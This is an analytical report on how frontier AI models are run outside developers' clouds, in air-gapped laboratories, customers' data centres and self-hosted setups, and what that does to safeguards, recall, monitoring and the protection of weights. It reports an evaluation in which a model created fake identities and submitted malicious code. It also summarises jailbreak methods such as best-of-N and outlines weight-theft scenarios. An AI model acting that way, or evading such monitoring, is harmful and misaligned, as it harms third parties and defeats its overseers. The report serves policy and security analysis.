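Scientists at the three laboratories use o3 from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. They can send prompts but have no access to the model's weights. Venado's administrators have more power because they control the machine that stores the weights, though it is unclear whether encryption prevents them from reading the weights. Triad National Security, a private contractor, manages their laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

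If the laboratories can read o3's weights, they have the skill and a reason to retrain it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype that the three laboratories trained together. In each round, each laboratory trained the prototype on its own data, then software averaged the three sets of weights and sent the result back to all three for the next round. Si Hammond, an NNSA programme director, said the agency would need a lasting ability to retrain models on classified data. The project's leader complained that commercial models often answer the agency's questions badly. None of this shows that anyone has retrained o3. If someone retrained it on weapons data, the new weights would presumably be classified too, and OpenAI would need staff with clearances to examine them.

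The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, according to Vox, so somebody presumably has to carry updates in, as OpenAI did with the first weights. There is no clear evidence that a newer model has been installed since. Vox was still describing o3 in April 2026, and a later OpenAI post refers to "advanced reasoning models" on Venado without naming them. In December 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the Energy Department to explore more joint work (OpenAI, *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy*, 2025). In July 2026, NNSA announced plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which could run newer models (NNSA, 2026).

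OpenAI scheduled o3's removal from its API for December 11, 2026. API customers have to switch to another model by then, but Los Alamos can keep using its copy for as long as it likes.

OpenAI probably sees very little of what the scientists ask. In January 2025, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. OpenAI can learn from such a review which projects use the model, but it would learn much more from a log of prompts, and the review depends on what the laboratory chooses to show the reviewers.

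Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI, from the laboratory, or from a reporter the laboratory allowed to visit. Van der Weij posted extracts from the Vox article on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter expected most of the relevant facts to be classified and suggested asking why officials had released the rest. There could be similar installations that nobody has announced.

### What an air gap does to the safeguards

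The air gap at Los Alamos isolates the whole classified network, not just the one machine. Scientists at the other two laboratories also use this network.

The air gap makes theft over the internet much harder, because a stolen password is useless to someone who cannot connect to the network. A thief would need an accomplice inside, a way into the building or equipment tampered with before installation. But an insider could copy a model quickly. If o3 takes up 350 gigabytes, like Meta's OPT-175B (OpenAI has not published o3's size), sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take nearly eight hours, during which a defender might notice. Copying it to a portable drive that writes a gigabyte per second would take about six minutes. A weapons laboratory probably has better defences against this than most companies, since it already has to stop people from smuggling out nuclear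 secrets.

The developer can no longer monitor accounts, because the barrier that keeps the model's weights inside the network also keeps the logs there. The laboratory can monitor its users itself, and it knows them far better than OpenAI knows most of its customers. But it may be worse at recognising misuse of a language model than OpenAI, which has watched for misuse across a very large number of accounts.

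OpenAI also loses a source of information about the model's mistakes. If o3 gives a weapons scientist a confident wrong answer, OpenAI will hear about it only if someone is permitted to report it. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion worried less about o3 seizing power than about its "catastrophic willingness to bluff", and hoped scientists used it only for work they could check.

Classifiers can work behind an air gap, but somebody has to install and update them. Anthropic responded to the June bypass of Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier within weeks. An air-gapped copy would stay vulnerable for longer, because someone would have to carry in the new classifier and the site's security staff would probably want to inspect it first. This delay matters less at Los Alamos than it would on a public service, since cleared scientists have little reason to look for ways around the safeguards.

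Refusal training is part of the model's weights, so it works without an outside connection. The model's refusal behavior, including any mistaken refusals, stays as it was on delivery unless the laboratory retrains the model or receives a new one.

Installing a model in a government network changes the developer's ability to recall it more than anything else. AWS could cut off Fable 5 within hours, but OpenAI has no comparable way to shut off its model on Venado. OpenAI could ask Los Alamos to delete the weights, and the laboratory might well agree. If the laboratory refused, OpenAI would have to rely on its contract in a dispute with the government that owns the machine. The government therefore has a good reason to want a copy, because no company can then withdraw a tool that government weapons scientists depend on.

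### Models served from a classified cloud

An outside company may still operate a model on a classified network. Cloud companies run separate data centres for secret government work, with staff who hold security clearances. Agencies send prompts to models in these data centres over a classified network.

Under its early 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud and keeps full control of its safeguards, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. It can run and update classifiers to check whether the military is respecting the agreement's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI engineers with security clearances support the system, and its safety researchers help oversee it. The company also said it would not put models on edge devices (hardware in the field, such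 as drones), where it could not supervise their use.

This is OpenAI's description of its own contract, but the technical part is plausible. A classified cloud can be as isolated from the internet as Venado, though its operator's staff work inside the secure network and update the system as part of their job. Under the Los Alamos arrangement, the laboratory operates the computer, and OpenAI's cleared researchers review uses and give advice.

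A developer that keeps control of its safeguards can still choose how strict to make them. Documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says it does not supply the Pentagon with models that lack safety training. Both statements can be true, because a model can have safety training and still refuse very little. The military also has legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. For example, an analyst might need to know how a missile works for routine work, but a model trained for the public might decline to explain it.

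### Confirmed examples

Agencies can also use a developer's ordinary service. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available through ChatGPT Enterprise, which is approved under FedRAMP, the US programme for vetting cloud services. OpenAI still controls the model, as it does for a business customer.

| Developer | Government use | Who operates the model | Does the government have a copy? |
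|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 on Venado | Los Alamos | Yes |
| OpenAI | Pentagon's classified network | Cloud company, with OpenAI controlling the safeguards | Apparently not |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise | OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic | Mythos at the National Security Agency | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google, xAI | Research agreements with the Energy Department | Unclear | Unclear |

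The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, has used Mythos with interruptions. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported in June that some of the agency's staff could no longer use it. This suggests that the model ran on someone else's machines, although the NSA could also have ordered staff to stop using a local copy. By August, the NSA had permission to keep using Mythos experimentally, according to CNews (2026), a Russian trade publication summarising The New York Times. The agency was testing the defences of American networks and looking for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

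The same article describes a recall ordered by the customer. In July, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, the armed forces ordered contractors to remove all Anthropic software from military systems by September 1. A month later, they told the contractors to wait. The planned removal would have taken more than a month, even though the customer wanted it, because contractors had built the software into other systems. Cutting off an API key takes moments, but the systems that depend on it then stop working.

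The evidence for Google and xAI is weaker. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists both, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, as partners in the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. A company can join such a programme by offering an API, chips or advice, so the list does not show that a laboratory received any company's model weights.

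The Venado installation is better documented than any outside the United States. NATO's reported access to Mythos came through Project Glasswing, which did not include the model's weights.

### What government testers receive

Some government bodies want a model to find out how dangerous it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with the developer's classifiers switched off, because a blocked answer would hide what the model could have done. A tester who saw only Claude Opus 5.5's blocked attempts on CyScenarioBench might conclude that the model was harmless. That conclusion would be badly wrong if someone stole the weights or got around the classifier.

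The model can still refuse requests with the classifiers turned off, so testers may also need a version without refusal training to measure its full ability. They need the ordinary version as well, to see how well the safeguards work.

The developer can keep the weights and run the unfiltered model on its own machines, where testers send it prompts. This is probably how AISI usually works, but it is unclear what it receives in each case and on what terms. Having the weights would allow further tests, such as reading the model's internal activations or trying to fine-tune it for harmful tasks. The developer could offer both through a supervised service, so that no other organization has to hold the weights.

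Testing can cause harm even if the weights never leave the developer. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that during an AISI evaluation, Anthropic's model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. Anthropic called the behaviour severe. An unfiltered model that can act on the internet needs close containment regardless of who holds the weights.

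In the United States, companies give the government access voluntarily. An executive order of June 2026 asks them to provide their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished its testing framework by early August but has kept it confidential. Companies do not have to publish test results or say whether they took part, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company submitted GPT-6 Astra. The government can also influence a release without having a copy of the model. Fortune (2026), citing The Information, reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of a new model because of security concerns.

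A top official says the NSA, which has a key role in the testing programme, wants access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026). Unlike a body that only evaluates models, the NSA could also use them to find weaknesses in foreign networks. If a developer gives it an unfiltered model for testing, the terms need to specify whether its operational staff may use that model too. With hosted access, the developer could at least close the account when the test ends.

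## Running closed models inside customers' own data centres

Los Alamos got its copy of o3 under a special agreement with OpenAI. Ordinary companies can now also have a closed model in their own buildings, but on much tighter terms. On December 2, 2026, Amazon announced that Claude could run in AWS AI Factories, which are racks AWS installs and operates in space the customer provides. AWS also offers OpenAI's models this way.

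### What AWS installs

An AI Factory is roughly a private section of Amazon's cloud installed in a customer's own data centre. When AWS introduced the product in December 2025, its chief executive, Matt Garman, compared it to "a private AWS region", according to TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure*. AWS supplies accelerators (its own Trainium chips or Nvidia's GPUs), networking, storage and databases. In *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), Amazon promises the same security and operating standards as in AWS's own regions. Only the customer can use the machines, unless it shares them with organisations it trusts, such as other agencies in a national AI programme.

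The customer's staff would notice little difference from the cloud. Their software sends requests to the same Bedrock interface, and they can use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, or Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. Prompts, answers and any data the system retains stay in the building, as HeadTopics reports from Anthropic's diagram, and the automated safety checks run there too.

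AWS still manages and updates the installation from outside. According to Business Quarter, each AI Factory has a parent region in the public cloud, and administrators manage the factory with the same tools they would use there. A customer's data leave the building only if the customer connects its work to services in the parent region. But that region could be in another country, so a regulator might accept where a bank's data are stored and still object that someone abroad can change or stop a system the bank depends on.

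Amazon's announcement also introduced Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Claude carries out long, multi-step tasks. For this service, Amazon promises only that the data stay within AWS, according to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026). Computertrends' *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků* adds that Bedrock stores the agent's memory and session history. A customer whose data must stay in the building would need to check where Bedrock keeps these records.

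### Models and customers

Customers can choose Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku and, in some regions, Claude Fable. DonanımHaber's *Şirketler artık yapay zeka modellerini kendi veri merkezlerinde çalıştırabilecek* (2026), which relays Anthropic's page, adds that new Claude models will come to AI Factories as they become available in AWS's regions. These customers should therefore be able to keep up with new releases, which is much harder at an air-gapped site.

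Fable is the most sensitive model on the list, because any data centre that holds its weights also holds those of Mythos. It is unclear why Fable's availability depends on the region. Anthropic may want to keep it out of certain countries, or AWS may be short of machines to run it.

It is less clear which OpenAI models customers can run on premises, because several reports say AWS offers them without naming them. Mynavi News' *OpenAIとAWSが協業拡大、サイバーセキュリティ向けAIモデル「GPT-6 Cyber」をBedrockで提供* (2026) covers OpenAI's announcement of the previous day, which put Astra and the coding tool Codex on Bedrock, along with GPT-6 Cyber, Sol and Luna for eligible security customers. That list describes Bedrock in general, so it does not show which models customers can run in their own data centres. GPT-6 Cyber would be the riskiest to run there, because OpenAI has relaxed its safeguards and would find it harder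 to monitor how customers used it.

Reports also differ on whether anyone uses the service yet. Wheatley wrote that Akbank, a Turkish bank, is already using Claude on premises for customer support and risk management, and Sabah's *Şirketler yapay zekayı kendi sunucularında çalıştırabilecek* (2026) lists the bank among Claude's users. Amazon, however, names Akbank among several organisations "looking to bring Claude on-premises", and DonanımHaber reports that Anthropic calls the bank a potential user.

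The cautious version is probably right. Business Quarter reports that AWS told customers to expect installation to take three to six months once a suitable data centre is ready. A customer that handed over its data centre on the day of the announcement would have a working system between March and June 2027. Akbank could have one sooner if it already had an AI Factory for other work, but nothing in Amazon's wording suggests that it did.

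The other two organisations Amazon names are Brazilian. Forlex makes legal software, and its technology chief says many law firms need to keep clients' data in their own data centres. Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, is only exploring the service. Its head of cloud architecture, Fabiano Sanches, said the company was still weighing whether the service was technically feasible and made economic sense, according to Infobae. It is quite possible that no customer had a copy of Claude in its own building when Amazon made the announcement.

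### What Nitro v7 protects

AWS presented the on-premises service and Nitro v7, a new version of the system underneath its servers, at the same conference, according to Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026). Amazon says it provides zero operator access for both Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs.

Amazon presents the feature as a way to protect customers' data. UA.News' *AWS to enable Claude in customer data centers*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the protection covers prompts, answers and uploaded files.

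AWS needs to protect the weights from the customer, but public descriptions of the service leave out how it does so. Nitro v7 probably provides part of the protection, since a server that AWS's own technicians cannot sign in to should also be closed to the customer's technicians. Amazon says that AWS meets the security requirements Anthropic set, and UA.News reports that Nitro v7 was one of the reasons Anthropic agreed to put Claude in customers' buildings. Anthropic may have wanted customers to trust the service with their data, but it had at least as much reason to worry about its weights.

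A plausible design would use confidential computing, with a key service that releases the key to the weights only after a server proves which software it is running. If AWS does this, the strength of the protection depends on where the key service is, how often a server must contact it, and what happens when someone opens the server's case. Amazon has advertised the feature without answering these questions, and NCC Group's 2023 review of Nitro is too old to answer them.

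The December announcement covers running Claude, and accounts of it do not mention customers fine-tuning Claude on site. For now, this leaves out the risky combination of retraining a model and running it unseen. AWS advertises AI Factories for training models as well as running them, so the machines would be capable of both.

### Gemini, Grok and the claim to be first

Since 2025, Los Alamos has had o3 on its own supercomputer, and Google has offered Gemini on premises through Google Distributed Cloud, its closest counterpart to AI Factories. Customers can also get Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, on Dell hardware. Wheatley was therefore wrong to say, when introducing the service, that the most advanced models had until then run in the cloud. Amazon itself claims only that the service is a first for Claude, which seems to be true.

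AWS was late to this market. When it launched AI Factories in 2025, the analyst Bob O'Donnell wrote that other large cloud companies and model developers already had on-premises products. A year earlier, according to O'Donnell in *Amazon is building AI "factories" to run Trainium and GPU racks*, AWS had shown no interest in putting its AI hardware in customers' data centres. TechTarget lists Oracle, HPE, Lenovo and Dell among companies that already sold comparable hardware.

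Google Distributed Cloud comes in a connected form, which resembles an AI Factory, and an air-gapped one. With air-gapped Gemini, Google gives up more control than Anthropic does with AWS, since it cannot update the model or turn it off remotely. The weights are also harder to protect, because an air-gapped server cannot contact a key service at Google for authorization to start. Whatever unlocks the weights has to be in the same building, so a thief with enough time and skill could use the key and the machine there to decrypt them.

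This resembles the Los Alamos installation, except that Google sells it as a product. OpenAI could negotiate terms with a single laboratory and send its weights there under guard. A company that sells to many customers has to rely more on the hardware to protect the weights, because it cannot know every site as well as OpenAI presumably knows Los Alamos.

If the customer operates the Dell machines that run Grok, xAI is relying on encryption and its contract to protect the weights. If xAI or a contractor operates them, the arrangement is closer to AWS's.

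### Licences to run the weights oneself

The French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere license models to business customers to run themselves. The customer receives the weights, installs them on machines it owns or rents, and has its own engineers run them. Both companies also publish the weights of some models, but these licences let customers install commercial models that the general public is not permitted to use in the same way.

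The developer relies mostly on the licence to stop customers from sharing the model or running it after they stop paying, which hardware is supposed to prevent in an AI Factory. If a customer does either, the developer has to find out and go to court.

In return, the customer does not depend on anyone else from day to day. It can disconnect the machines from the internet, decide when to change versions and keep working if the developer's own service goes down. But Business Quarter points out that AWS's customers do not have to operate the model themselves. Trained engineers and spare accelerators are hard to find, so AWS's version will be the only practical one for many companies.

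Cohere and Mistral also have less to lose from a leak than Anthropic does. Their models are less capable than the best Claude models, and each company already publishes some of its weights. A leak of one of their commercial models would cost them sales, while a thief could use a leaked copy of Fable for cyberattacks.

### How the threats differ from those in a cloud region

Amazon's guards control physical access to the servers in an AWS region, but in an AI Factory the customer employs the guards. The customer is therefore a custodian of the weights, even though AWS operates the racks and the customer should not be able to read what is on them.

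Amazon also has a reason to protect Claude that its customers lack. Clubic reports that Amazon is due to own 14.7 per cent of Anthropic after the company's stock market flotation. A customer caught stealing the weights would risk a lawsuit and losing its service, but it would not damage its own investment.

Copying the model's weights from a disk would probably be useless, since AWS should be storing them encrypted. An attacker would have to open a running server and read its memory or the signals between its chips. Physical attacks have already worked on Intel's and AMD's confidential computing hardware. A customer could spend weeks on this in a locked room that no Amazon employee would enter. AWS would presumably see the server go offline in its management system, but that also happens when a server breaks.

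Most customers would have little reason to steal the model's weights. A bank that can already use Claude would gain only by no longer having to pay for it or follow Anthropic's usage policy. The bank's employees are more likely to steal them. A technician with a debt or a grudge could act without the bank's approval, and a foreign intelligence service may find it easier to recruit someone at a bank than at one of Amazon's own data centres.

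It is also unclear who will maintain the machines. Larry Carvalho, an analyst, told TechTarget that on-site hardware needs people to install and repair it. Amazon has partners who can install Outposts, its older product for customers' buildings, but Carvalho expected some customers to want Amazon itself to take responsibility for AI Factories. If partners do the work, their staff will handle servers that hold Claude's weights, and someone will also have to take away failed drives.

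If ten agencies in a national AI programme share one installation, there is one site to defend instead of ten. But more people have a reason to be in the building, and nine of the agencies depend on the security of the tenth.

#### Governments and seizure

A host country's government can also put pressure on a cloud region, by sending police to the building or threatening AWS's local staff. AI Factories increase this risk because they can go into countries where Amazon has no region, and because the customer may be the government. Amazon sells the product to public agencies, and the Brazilian state controls Petrobras. A state customer could have the machines in its own building, engineers to work on them and the power to make an investigation legal.

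Anthropic's 2025 security commitments did not cover attacks by states that target the company specifically. That exclusion was easier to accept when such a state would have had to break into Amazon's data centres. If AWS installs the servers in a government ministry, that state already has physical access to the hardware. Choosing customers and countries carefully would then protect the weights more than any chip improvement AWS is likely to make soon.

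Police, creditors or soldiers could also seize the machines. A factory's racks are a more obvious target than those in a cloud region because they serve a single customer or group, whereas a dispute with one customer gives little reason to take racks that serve many others. AWS could try to recover its hardware, but it might have to go through a court in the country that took it.

Unplugging the servers would help protect the weights, because ordinary server memory quickly loses its contents without power, leaving only the encrypted file on the disks. Whoever has the disks could wait for someone to find a way to decrypt the file, but the model might be years out of date by then. The greater danger is a government that takes over the building and leaves the servers running.

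#### A customer who cuts the connection

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, AWS had strong reasons to cooperate and could do so from its own data centres. An AI Factory customer may instead want to keep the model running. If Washington again ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, the order would cover nearly everyone at a Turkish bank or a Brazilian oil company, and AWS would have to send the command to stop the model over a connection that the customer could unplug.

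If a customer cut the link to the parent region, the keys would determine how long the model kept running. If a server needs permission from the region only when it starts, the model could run until the next restart, which the customer could put off for a long time. If the server has to renew its permission every 24 hours, the customer could keep the model for at most a day, but an accidental break in the cable would also stop the model within a day. A shorter renewal period gives Anthropic more control but makes the service less reliable, so the two companies and their customers want different settings. Amazon has not published the setting it uses.

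The model would keep running without updates to its safety checks until its permission expired. AWS could still respond by refusing to repair the hardware or supply new models. AWS would be the natural company to act, because its customers may have no separate agreement with the developer. Amazon advertised AI Factories in 2025 as a way to get models without negotiating a contract with each developer.

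## Whether open-weight competition pushes closed developers on-premises

Anthropic exposed its weights to new risks when it agreed to let AWS install Claude in customers' buildings. One possible reason is that those customers already had an alternative. TechCrunch, relayed in UA.News' *AWS cloud service to allow running Claude model in data centers*, suggested that the service could win over organisations that increasingly run open-weight models on their own hardware. This is a journalist's inference about Anthropic's motives. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

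1. Some organisations cannot or will not send their data to an outside company.
2. Open-weight models serve these organisations on their own machines.
3. The quality gap between open and closed models is narrowing, so an organisation gives up less by choosing an open one.
4. A closed developer therefore loses these sales unless it offers its models on-premises too.

### Who keeps data in the building

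Organisations of this kind do exist. Infobae quotes Gökhan Gökçay, an Akbank executive, as saying that Turkish banks must keep their systems and data in the country. Daniel Bichuetti of Forlex cited Brazilian law firms' duty of confidentiality. According to the German article *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026), Anthropic also has chip makers and trading firms in mind. These companies may not be legally required to keep data in-house, but a leaked chip design or trading strategy could cost them far more than an AI system saves.

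It is harder to find out how many of them run open models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on work by the analyst firm RedMonk, reports that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026. OpenRouter passes requests on to many models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The Fireworks figure comes from the company's own funding announcement and is more recent than the OpenAI figure.

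Both numbers are some evidence that businesses find these models useful, but they only count requests sent to machines run by a third party, so they miss models running in private data centres. Counting those would require a survey of organisations, preferably one not run by a server vendor.

Model size is another obstacle. The best open models are Chinese, and @IT describes one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, as too large to run locally in practice. An organisation with room for an AI Factory could probably run it, but a law firm with a few servers would have to use a smaller, weaker model.

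Some customers choose open models for reasons unrelated to where their data goes. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was dealing with a cyberattack, safeguards on closed models blocked its requests for help, so it used an open model from Zhipu AI instead. Installing Claude on-premises might not have solved that problem, since AWS runs the safety checks there too.

### Is the gap narrowing?

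Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, they found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag was six months. Epoch's previous analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found a lag of three months.

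*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes a similar comparison using a different index. On December 3, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Lags at release show no clear trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

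The gap is wider for customers who avoid Chinese models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model by Raschka's measure, was 177 days behind. In July, the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models.

These measurements probably make open models look better than they are. Edwards and Emberson warn that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That estimate could be too high, because people running private tests often use outside hosts, which may run the open models badly.

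The lag also depends on the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open model at cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in which open models were about seven months behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the overall gap could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and find it harder to train on closed models' answers. This is a forecast, but its reasons are plausible.

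The claim that the gap is narrowing is therefore weak, at least when measured in time. The argument doesn't depend on it, though, because most customers need a model that can do a particular job, not the best one available. An open model that stays four months behind closed models will still become good enough for any given job four months after they do. RedMonk took the closed models of November 2025 as its standard for "good enough" and concluded that open models had reached it by April 2026, or July at the latest. Cloutier and colleagues similarly argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and multi-step tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

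### A bank chooses a model

The price of Claude in an AI Factory is not public, so this example uses invented numbers. A bank receives 2 million customer letters a year, and each one handled correctly by a model saves $20 of staff time. A perfect model would save $40 million a year. An open model on the bank's own machines costs $4 million a year to run, while a closed model on-premises costs $10 million and handles 90 per cent of the letters correctly. The price ratio is plausible, since Kimi K3 costs about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Claude Fable 5, according to @IT.

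Each percentage point of quality is worth $0.4 million, and the closed model costs $6 million more. The bank should pay the extra if the closed model's quality lead exceeds 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 percentage points.

| Letters the open model handles correctly | Gap, in points | Net saving, open model | Net saving, closed model | Most the closed developer could charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | $24m | $26m | $12m |
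| 75% | 15 | $26m | $26m | $10m |
| 80% | 10 | $28m | $26m | $8m |
| 85% | 5 | $30m | $26m | $6m |

The switching point stays at 15 points as the gap shrinks, unless the closed developer cuts its price. At $8 million a year, the closed model would cost only $4 million more, and the bank would keep it until the gap fell below 10 points. If each badly handled letter also cost $20 to fix, a point of quality would be worth twice as much, and the switching point at the original price would fall to 7.5 points. Closed models should therefore stay in use longest for work where errors are expensive.

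The gap on this job can also shrink while the time lag stays the same, because no model can get more than 100 per cent of the letters right. Once the best closed model gets nearly all of them right, an open model can catch up on letters while remaining months behind on harder work.

The last column of the table is a problem for the original argument. A narrower gap makes the on-premises market less attractive to a closed developer, because it cannot charge as much. If the bank had no usable open model, it might pay up to $36 million. Why would competition lead Anthropic to offer its models on-premises now, when it could have charged more before?

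Competition lowers the price a closed developer can charge, but it probably also gives the developer a reason to hurry, because customers no longer have to wait. A bank with no good alternative might once have waited for a closed model on terms it could accept. Now it can start with an open model, train its staff and build its software around it. Suppose replacing that system later would cost $3 million. With a 20-point gap, the closed model is worth only $2 million a year more, so the bank would need 18 months to recover the cost, and a better open model would probably arrive in the meantime.

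### Other reasons to go on-premises

Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) gives more ordinary reasons: some customers have laws to follow, others have space and power but need someone to build and run the system, and AI computing capacity is scarce everywhere. These reasons may be true but incomplete, since a company is unlikely to announce that it is worried about a free rival.

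Data-residency law explains Akbank's interest well, but it does not necessarily require the bank to keep data in its own building, since a cloud region in the same country might satisfy the law. Forlex's clients fit this explanation better because many of them need their own data centres. Petrobras also listed digital sovereignty among its requirements.

Distrust of American cloud companies is a poor explanation for this product, because AWS operates it and Amazon names no European customer. Cornelißen points out that the US CLOUD Act can give American authorities access to data that American companies control, and that AWS and Anthropic have not explained how the law applies to an AI Factory that AWS says it cannot see into. The customer also cannot keep the service if the US government forbids it. Anyone seriously worried about these risks would be better off with an open model, so distrust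 may create demand for open models that closed developers cannot win back with a product like this.

Hardware makers profit from on-premises AI whichever model runs on it, so their estimates of how much customers save by leaving the cloud deserve some suspicion. Nvidia publishes its own open models, the Nemotron series, partly to sell more chips, and its chief executive circulated a letter, which Dell also signed, against restricting open models.

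Amazon is in a similar position. It released the weights of Ergo on December 1, one day before announcing Claude on-premises. A customer who rents an AI Factory pays AWS whichever model it runs, so open models threaten AWS less than they threaten Anthropic. But AWS has to compete with Google, whose on-premises service already included Gemini.

The order of events provides a little more evidence. Google began offering Gemini on-premises in 2025, before open models were good enough by RedMonk's standard, so rivalry between cloud providers or sovereignty probably mattered more to Google than competition from open models. Claude followed a little over four months after Kimi K3 came out, which fits the competition argument better. But the arrival of Nitro v7, which UA.News names among Anthropic's reasons, would explain the timing just as well.

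Knowing who buys the service, and what they used before, would help to tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | Likely buyers | What they used before |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight competition | Firms free to choose where their data go, such as trading firms | An open model on their own machines |
| Data-residency law | Banks and agencies in countries without a suitable cloud region | No frontier model |
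| Distrust of American companies | Few, because AWS runs the service | An open model, which they keep |
| Hardware sales | Organisations with spare space or a large hardware order | Varies |
| Rivalry between cloud companies | Existing cloud customers | Claude in the cloud, or Gemini on-premises |

So far there is little to put in such a table. The three named organisations do not compare Claude with open models in the remarks Infobae quotes. Wheatley describes the target market as companies whose regulatory concerns have kept them from using frontier models. This favours the legal explanation if those companies used no models before. But Anthropic seems interested in customers who want other models. According to Cornelißen, it began letting organisations run its agent service in their own networks in November, with a model of their choice.

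Prices would also be useful evidence. If AWS gave bigger discounts on Claude after each strong open-weight release, especially to customers with an open model already installed, data-residency law could not easily explain the discounts.

### Holding the best models back

A closed developer can also respond to competition by keeping its strongest models in-house or offering them only to a few trusted customers. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April, mainly because it feared cyberattacks. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that comparable models had arrived. In its tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making open models look dangerous, but the US government's Center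 for AI Standards and Innovation also assessed GLM-5.3 and found it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Holding Mythos back gave defenders a head start of at most four and a half months, since Cloutier and colleagues wrote about GLM-5.3 on August 21.

The range of Claude models in AI Factories may reflect similar caution. Fable is available only in some countries, and the range that Wheatley and Cornelißen describe does not include Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra in late November, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, but it is unclear whether either is available on-premises.

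The missing models may not matter much to a bank that uses AI to answer letters. thezvi found that the top scores of Fable and Opus were both similar to those of Sol and Astra in most of the test results OpenAI published with its new models. If that holds for ordinary office work, a bank limited to Opus loses little except some ability in specialised fields such as cybersecurity, where Anthropic has the most reason to be careful.

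Restricting a model also makes distillation harder, because competitors can collect fewer of its answers. On-premises customers pose a particular risk, because Anthropic cannot see what they ask or what they do with the answers. If a customer used Claude to train an open model and then published it, Anthropic's on-premises offering would have added to the competition it was meant to counter.

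## Detecting misuse when the developer cannot read the data

Many companies that pay for a closed model do not want outsiders to read or keep their prompts. The model's developer wants to catch people who use it for attacks, and the evidence may be spread over weeks of requests. A provider that agrees to zero data retention (ZDR) does not keep the requests that could show a pattern.

### What a check on single requests misses

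Providers have four main ways to look for misuse. A classifier can screen each request and answer as it passes through. Software can search an account's stored requests for patterns. Employees can read the conversations that software has flagged. And if another company hosts the model, that company can report what it finds to the developer.

Classifiers can work without stored data. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the Claude models the company considers risky enough for extra rules, says that real-time classifiers still check the traffic of customers with zero data retention (ZDR). But an attack may take many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Even if the safeguards miss the one that works, the hundreds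 of failed attempts before it would be easy to notice if anyone had kept a count.

Questions can also look harmless until someone puts them together. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives OpenAI's example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

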